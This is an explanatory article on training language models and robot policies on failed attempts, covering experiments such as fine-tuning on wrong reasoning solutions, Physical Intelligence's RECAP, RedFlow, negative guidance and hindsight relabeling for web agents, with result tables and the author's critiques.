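If a failure shows what to avoid, training a model to copy it should make the model worse. Sometimes the opposite happens. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* reports an experiment with 19,000 correct solutions and 19,000 wrong ones to the same problems, all from a dataset of responses by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each set gave these results:

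| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Wrong solutions | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Correct solutions | 52.8% | 39.4% |

Training on correct solutions worked better, but training on wrong ones still provided most of the benefit. Long attempts by a reasoning model contain a lot of useful work even when they fail. In one example, a model adds up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It miscalculates 105 + 196 as 299 and gets 2,093. It then adds the numbers one by one, gets the correct total of 2,107, and identifies the conflict, but later returns to 2,093. A learner that copies this attempt also copies the checking. The Qwen model had much to learn about reasoning at length, and it could learn this from attempts with right or wrong answers.

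In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on solutions from Qwen3-8B. They found that training on wrong mathematical solutions often led to better results in other subjects than training on correct ones. The general scores below are averages of three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Mathematics, correct solutions | Mathematics, wrong solutions | General, correct solutions | General, wrong solutions |
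|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to the variety of wrong solutions, which makes those solutions harder to memorize and keeps the models' reasoning more varied. On new mathematics problems, the entropy of that reasoning was 1.01 after training on wrong solutions and 0.75 after training on correct ones. Zhu and colleagues' penalty-only training also kept entropy high.

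Many of the "wrong" solutions may not have been wrong, however. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematical solutions in a category called "evaluation system". Di and colleagues, who use the same categories, define this one as an incorrect reference answer or a failure to read the model's answer. If the classification is right, about 71% of these solutions were marked wrong because of grading errors.

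A second experiment fits this suspicion. Tian and colleagues also trained models on answers to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where only 23% of the errors fell into that category and nearly half were logical. Wrong answers then had a much smaller advantage on the unfamiliar subject, mathematics, with a lead of 3 to 4 points on the three smaller models and none on the two largest.

The general scores also depend partly on whether a model answers in the expected format. Before training, the Llama model scored 0.5% on one multiple-choice test, far below chance. Correct mathematical solutions may have taught the models habits that work badly on multiple-choice questions. The wrong solutions also presumably came more often from harder problems, which could make them better training material for reasons unrelated to their errors.

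Tian and colleagues train on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, giving more weight to examples whose loss is falling slowly. Their method doesn't require labels showing which solutions are wrong. Compared with ordinary training on the same mixture, it raised the mathematics average of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics from 52.7 to 55.2, and its general average from 65.6 to 67.3.

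### When to copy a failure and when to penalize it

Whether a learner should copy failures or penalize them depends partly on which model produced them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the learner gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem 10.7% of the time. Suppose also that a stronger model's failed solutions contain, on average, one wrong step in ten. A learner that perfectly copied only these failures would get 90% of its steps right and solve the problem 34.9% of the time.

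About 77.6% of the steps in the learner's failed attempts are right, a slightly smaller share than in all its attempts, so copying only the failures would lower its success rate to 7.9%.

This would explain why wrong solutions from DeepSeek-R1 helped a model with little experience of long reasoning. In Di and colleagues' experiment, the three models had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and copying wrong solutions made all of them worse. Even correct solutions can make a model worse if it has already learned from a better source. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* started from a model that had already trained on many R1 solutions. Fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions lowered its average score on four mathematics and programming benchmarks from 66.1 to 64.6, possibly because these solutions were worse than R1's.

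Penalizing that model's failures worked better, raising the average to 67.4 with the same penalty on every token. A language model and a process reward model then checked the wrong solutions for correct steps. Both classified steps containing about 26 million of the 118 million tokens as correct. Halving the penalty on those steps raised the average to 68.5. Training the model to copy those steps at half strength, while still penalizing the rest of each failed attempt, also beat the uniform penalty on the two AIME tests.

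## Robots trained on their own failed attempts

In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported good results from RECAP, a method that trains robots on demonstrations together with their own attempts, as Kumar and colleagues had suggested. These attempts include failures as well as successes (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π*0.6*, 2025). The robots make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. They improved a great deal, but they also had more practice data and human corrections, so it is hard to tell how much the failures contributed. Several smaller studies from 2026 separate these effects better.

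The RECAP policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. It combines a 4-billion-parameter model of images and text with an 860-million-parameter network that generates movements. It first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence explains in its web article *π*0.6* (2025) that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that making it succeed every time is very hard. In their review *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, Sa, Park and colleagues (2026) likewise describe reinforcement learning from a robot's own practice as the key way to get past the limits of demonstrations.

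### How RECAP works

After fine-tuning the policy on demonstrations of one task, the developers repeat these steps:

1. Run the robot and label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, a person takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake.
2. Train a value function on all the data so far, including the demonstrations.
3. Use it to estimate the advantage of every recorded action, and mark the action as positive if the advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise.
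4. Train the policy to predict every recorded action, good or bad, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input.
5. When the robot acts, always give it the input "Advantage: positive".

Each round of training starts again from the general pretrained model, because continuing from the previous round's policy could let it drift.

The reward at each step is

- 0 if it is the last step of a successful attempt
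- −C if it is the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

In a successful attempt, the total reward from any moment onward is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. The value function learns to predict this total from the camera images. Slow progress and anything that makes failure more likely lower the prediction.

The advantage is the reward over 50 steps, plus the predicted value at the end, minus the predicted value at the start. Suppose the robot reaches for the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, when the value function predicts 400 more steps. If it grasps the handle well and the prediction falls to 330 steps, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = +20. If it grasps the handle at a bad angle and the prediction rises to 500, the advantage is −150. The robot may only get stuck later, when it tries to insert the portafilter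 into the machine, but with a good value function, the advantage is negative at the grasp that caused the problem.

The developers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's new attempts count as positive.

Amin and colleagues always mark human corrections as positive, whatever the value function estimates, because they assume that an expert's corrective actions are always good. The rule probably also helps because a careful recovery from a bad position could be too slow to pass the threshold. They still use the value function's estimates to mark the robot's own actions in the same attempt, including the mistake that made the person step in.

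This part of RECAP resembles DAgger, because the corrections start from situations that the robot's own actions led to. But Amin and colleagues think corrections aren't enough, because taking over disrupts the attempt, experts don't always intervene equally well, and corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed.

### What the negative examples can add

RECAP's conditioning is closely related to success-only training. Russo's formula for success-only training also applies to RECAP, with "above the threshold" in place of "successful". It then relates an action's probability in the data to its probability under a policy that fits the data perfectly and receives the input "positive". In this ideal case, copying only the positive actions would give the same policy, so the negative ones would add nothing at this stage.

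They can still help in other ways. The value function needs failures to learn what leads to them. Real networks also generalize better with more data, which is Physical Intelligence's stated reason for keeping the bad actions. And the developers can exaggerate the difference between the positive actions and the data as a whole by sampling from

π(a) · ( π(a | positive) / π(a) )^β

Suppose the robot uses two grips equally often, and the first earns a positive mark 60% of the time and the second 20%. The policy then chooses the first grip 75% of the time with β = 1 and 90% of the time with β = 2. To allow β above 1, training omits the mark in 30% of cases, so the same network also learns π(a), which includes the bad actions. Amin and colleagues mostly used β = 1, because high values can cause overly aggressive movements.

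### Espresso, laundry and boxes

The most informative baseline is the same pretrained model fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task. The table shows how much additional data RECAP used and how successes per hour changed.

| Task | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | About 50% higher |
| Mixed laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
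| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Box assembly | 1,200 | 720 | About doubled |

The mixed laundry included 11 kinds of item, but the measurement used only button-up shirts, which are among the hardest to fold. Failure rates on the mixed laundry and espresso tasks fell by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except mixed laundry. (The company's web article adds that the espresso success rate more than doubled. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since going from below 50% to above 90% would cut failures by much more than half.)

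Box assembly became slower after the first round of practice and improved only after the second. In longer demonstrations, the robots made espresso for 13 hours, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence wrote that partners were using its models to solve real-world problems.

### How much of the gain came from failures

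Nobody trained a robot with only the failed attempts removed from its data, so these results don't directly show how much the failures contributed to the improvement. The T-shirt task used no human corrections, so they can't explain the improvement there. But the robot was already close to its maximum success rate on that task after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and it improved mostly in speed. The developers also set the threshold for this task so that only about 10% of the data counted as positive. The robot was therefore mostly learning to imitate its best moments, many of which presumably came from successful attempts.

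Another test aimed to remove a specific fault. A T-shirt lay flat on the table in a position from which the baseline policy often folded it incorrectly, and an attempt counted as a success only if the collar ended up centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, RECAP succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues write that it learned this without any human corrections, which would make this test their strongest evidence for learning from failure. But their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test and about 1,000 without. If the final policy was trained on the corrected attempts, a person had shown the robot what to do.

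Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with two other methods on the T-shirt task, using the same practice data. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which weights the copied actions by advantage, as implicit Q-learning does, had a reasonable success rate, but the robot worked much more slowly. PPO didn't perform well, and the researchers had to limit how far each update could move the policy to keep training stable on old data. Neither method clearly improved on fine-tuning with demonstrations, while RECAP had by far the highest throughput.

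This suggests that how training uses the data matters a lot, but the comparison isn't entirely even because AWR and PPO started from π0.6, an ordinary supervised model, while RECAP started from a version that had already trained with advantage marks. Amin and colleagues found that this version was better than π0.6 after fine-tuning on demonstrations.

Two further runs would help isolate the effect of the failures. One would copy only the successful attempts. The other would train the value function on all the data and the policy only on positive actions. Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for their wheeled robot and found that using collisions only in the value estimates gave a gain small enough to be due to chance.

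### Corrections from similar successful moments

*RedFlow* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that removed the poor attempts. The method doesn't need a person to correct the robot, because it looks for corrections in the robot's other attempts. If the robot misses a cup in one attempt and grasps it in another, the successful movement shows roughly what the robot should have done in the failed attempt.

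RedFlow uses a separate model to estimate how far along the task the robot is at each moment. It scores each short movement by how much this estimate rises around the time of the movement, adding a bonus if the whole attempt succeeded and subtracting a penalty if it failed. It then groups moments with similar progress and similar joint positions. Within each group, it averages the good movements, giving the best ones more weight, and uses the result as the target for correcting the bad ones.

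The loss has three parts. The first trains the policy to copy each recorded movement, with a weight that depends on the movement's score. The second pushes the policy away from bad movements when it comes too close to them, and the third pulls it toward the targets.

Yan and colleagues tested RedFlow on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks in four groups of ten. For each group, they collected 1,536 attempts from the starting policy and no more during training. RedFlow raised average success from 56.2% to 68.2%, compared with 62.3% for AWR, 60.8% for implicit Q-learning, 59.5% for conservative Q-learning and 58.7% for DPO. They then removed parts of the method on three of the four groups:

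| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Full method | 72.5% |
| Without the low-quality attempts | 68.0% |
| Without the high-quality attempts | 62.4% |
| Without pushing away from bad movements | 68.8% |
| Without the targets | 63.5% |
| Without either | 65.7% |

Training without the low-quality attempts still produced about 10 of the 14.6 points of improvement, so those attempts account for less than a third of it. That share may be an overestimate, because removing the attempts also reduced the amount of training data.

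In the last two rows, pushing away from bad movements without offering a target was slightly worse than doing neither, but adding the push when targets were also given raised success by 3.7 points. This makes sense because a robot arm can move away from a bad movement in many directions, most of them useless.

The targets can be wrong too. If the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two movements leads straight into it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a target isn't guaranteed to be a good action, and the matching ignores the exact positions of objects. Still, on three real-robot tasks with 100 trials each, RedFlow raised average success from 56.7% to 74.7%. The largest gain was in folding clothes, from 36% to 67%.

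### Failures as negative guidance

Another approach leaves the failures out of the main policy and uses them only when the robot acts. Many robot policies generate a movement by starting with random noise and refining it in small steps. Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, train two such generators on top of a shared image and language model, one on successful attempts and the other on failures. If s and f are the refinements that the two generators propose, the robot uses

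s − λf, with λ = α(1 − cos(s, f))

The cosine is 1 when the two proposals point in the same direction, so λ is zero and the failures have no effect. As the proposals diverge, the cosine falls and the push away from failure gets stronger. This helps avoid pushing the robot away from the correct early steps of failed attempts, since a robot usually reaches toward an object in the same way whether or not it later drops the object.

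The failures come from a pretrained policy's own attempts. The researchers also had a motion planner correct some of these failures and added the corrected versions to the successful data. The next table separates the two uses on simulated tasks, with 150 trials each:

| Task | Successes only | With negative guidance | With corrected failures | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a peg upright | 71.3% | 81.3% | 76.7% | 90.7% |
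| Put a bowl on a plate and a spoon in the bowl | 38.6% | 50.7% | 45.3% | 56.7% |

Negative guidance added 10 to 14 points with or without the corrected failures. The peg scores without guidance may be a copying error, because they match the scores for another task in Zheng and colleagues' main results. Those results give the peg scores as 70.7% and 80.0%, which would make the gains from guidance about 11 points.

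The corrections helped much more in tests with unfamiliar objects and cluttered tables. Training on successes alone gave success rates of 11–16% on three tasks. Adding corrected failures raised these rates by 25 to 44 percentage points, and the full method added another 7 to 9. A planner's demonstrations of the right movement therefore improved success rates in these tests several times as much as the raw failures did.

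The test that best isolated the effect of the guidance used a real robot arm picking up a yellow cube. With the same trained model, turning the guidance on raised successes from 25 to 46 out of 50. This gain is very large, but it comes from a single easy task and a model fine-tuned on only 50 good attempts and 50 failures. On LIBERO, the full method scored 98.4%, compared with an already high 96.9% for the underlying policy.

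Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, train a policy using information about where each attempt failed. They run the policy in a simulated copy of the real scene, where a program has access to every object's position and can divide the task into stages. If the robot grasps a block but fails to place it, the grasp gets some credit and the placing stage gets none. In 90 trials on real robots, the trained policy succeeded 84.4% of the time in familiar conditions and 72.2% in unfamiliar ones. PPO, which learned only from the final outcome, had 3 fewer successes in familiar conditions and 4 fewer in unfamiliar ones, so the benefit of locating the failure is uncertain.

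### Relabeling a failure with what it achieved

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) popularized relabeling a failed attempt with the goal it did reach. This is easy when the goal is a position, because the recording contains the robot's final position, but harder when the goal is a sentence, because someone has to work out which instruction the robot in effect followed.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that understands video to relabel failed attempts. In one task, a robot had to put a green container in a bowl but often picked up a roll of tape instead. If the robot put the tape in the bowl, the video model could relabel the attempt as "put the tape in the bowl". It could also classify an attempt as achieving nothing useful. After relabeling an attempt, the video model checked all eight attempts in the group against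 the new instruction, and the policy trained with GRPO on both the original and the relabeled group.

Relabeling is particularly useful when the robot never succeeds, since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. On the real robot, the starting policy had a success rate of zero. After 160 attempts, relabeling had raised it to 56%, compared with 22% for plain GRPO. In simulation, relabeling matched GRPO's best performance with about a fifth as many attempts.

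Several controls suggest that the new labels were responsible for the improvement. Rewording the original instruction, having the video model score the attempts against that instruction, and using random rewards each helped only a little. In a simulated task of closing a microwave door, success rose from 0% to 94% with relabeling. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among the groups but left the movements and rewards unchanged, the final success rate was 0%.

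The method requires new attempts throughout training, so it isn't offline. Xu and colleagues also adapted an older method that imitates the relabeled attempts. After 20 training steps on one group of tasks, the adapted method had a success rate of 1.5%, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method.

Imitating relabeled failures worked much better for software agents. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applied the idea offline to agents that browse websites and call software tools. For example, an agent asked to find a supplier below a certain price might compare seven and end up with one just above the limit. It failed, but its comparison correctly answers a slightly different request. One language model writes that request, and a second checks that the recorded attempt satisfies it.

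Ding started with 500 successful attempts and 3,000 failures on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and tested the trained agents on 200 other tasks:

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Copying the failures | 13.9% | 18.0% |
| Copying the failures, each marked as failed | 14.5% | 18.6% |
| Copying the successes | 17.8% | 22.3% |
| Successes plus relabeled failures | 26.5% | 29.9% |

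Relabeling gained about 8 points over training on successes alone, while marking the failures as failures made almost no difference. That mark is similar to RECAP's but cruder, because it covers the whole attempt and doesn't show which actions were good.

The relabeled dataset is about five times as large as the set of successes, which could explain some of the improvement. The Qwen model scored 20.4% when random requests were attached to the attempts, so roughly 6 points of its 8.7-point improvement seem to depend on accurate requests. Human reviewers judged 97.1% of a sample of accepted relabelings to be valid.

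An older model, GPT-3.5, produced all of these failures. Ding then ran two more rounds using failures from the trained Qwen model. These rounds raised its success rate from 26.5% to 27.9% and then to 28.2%. The share of failures that passed the checks fell from 71.5% to 66.0% over the three rounds, because the improved agent's failures were harder to turn into valid examples of something else.
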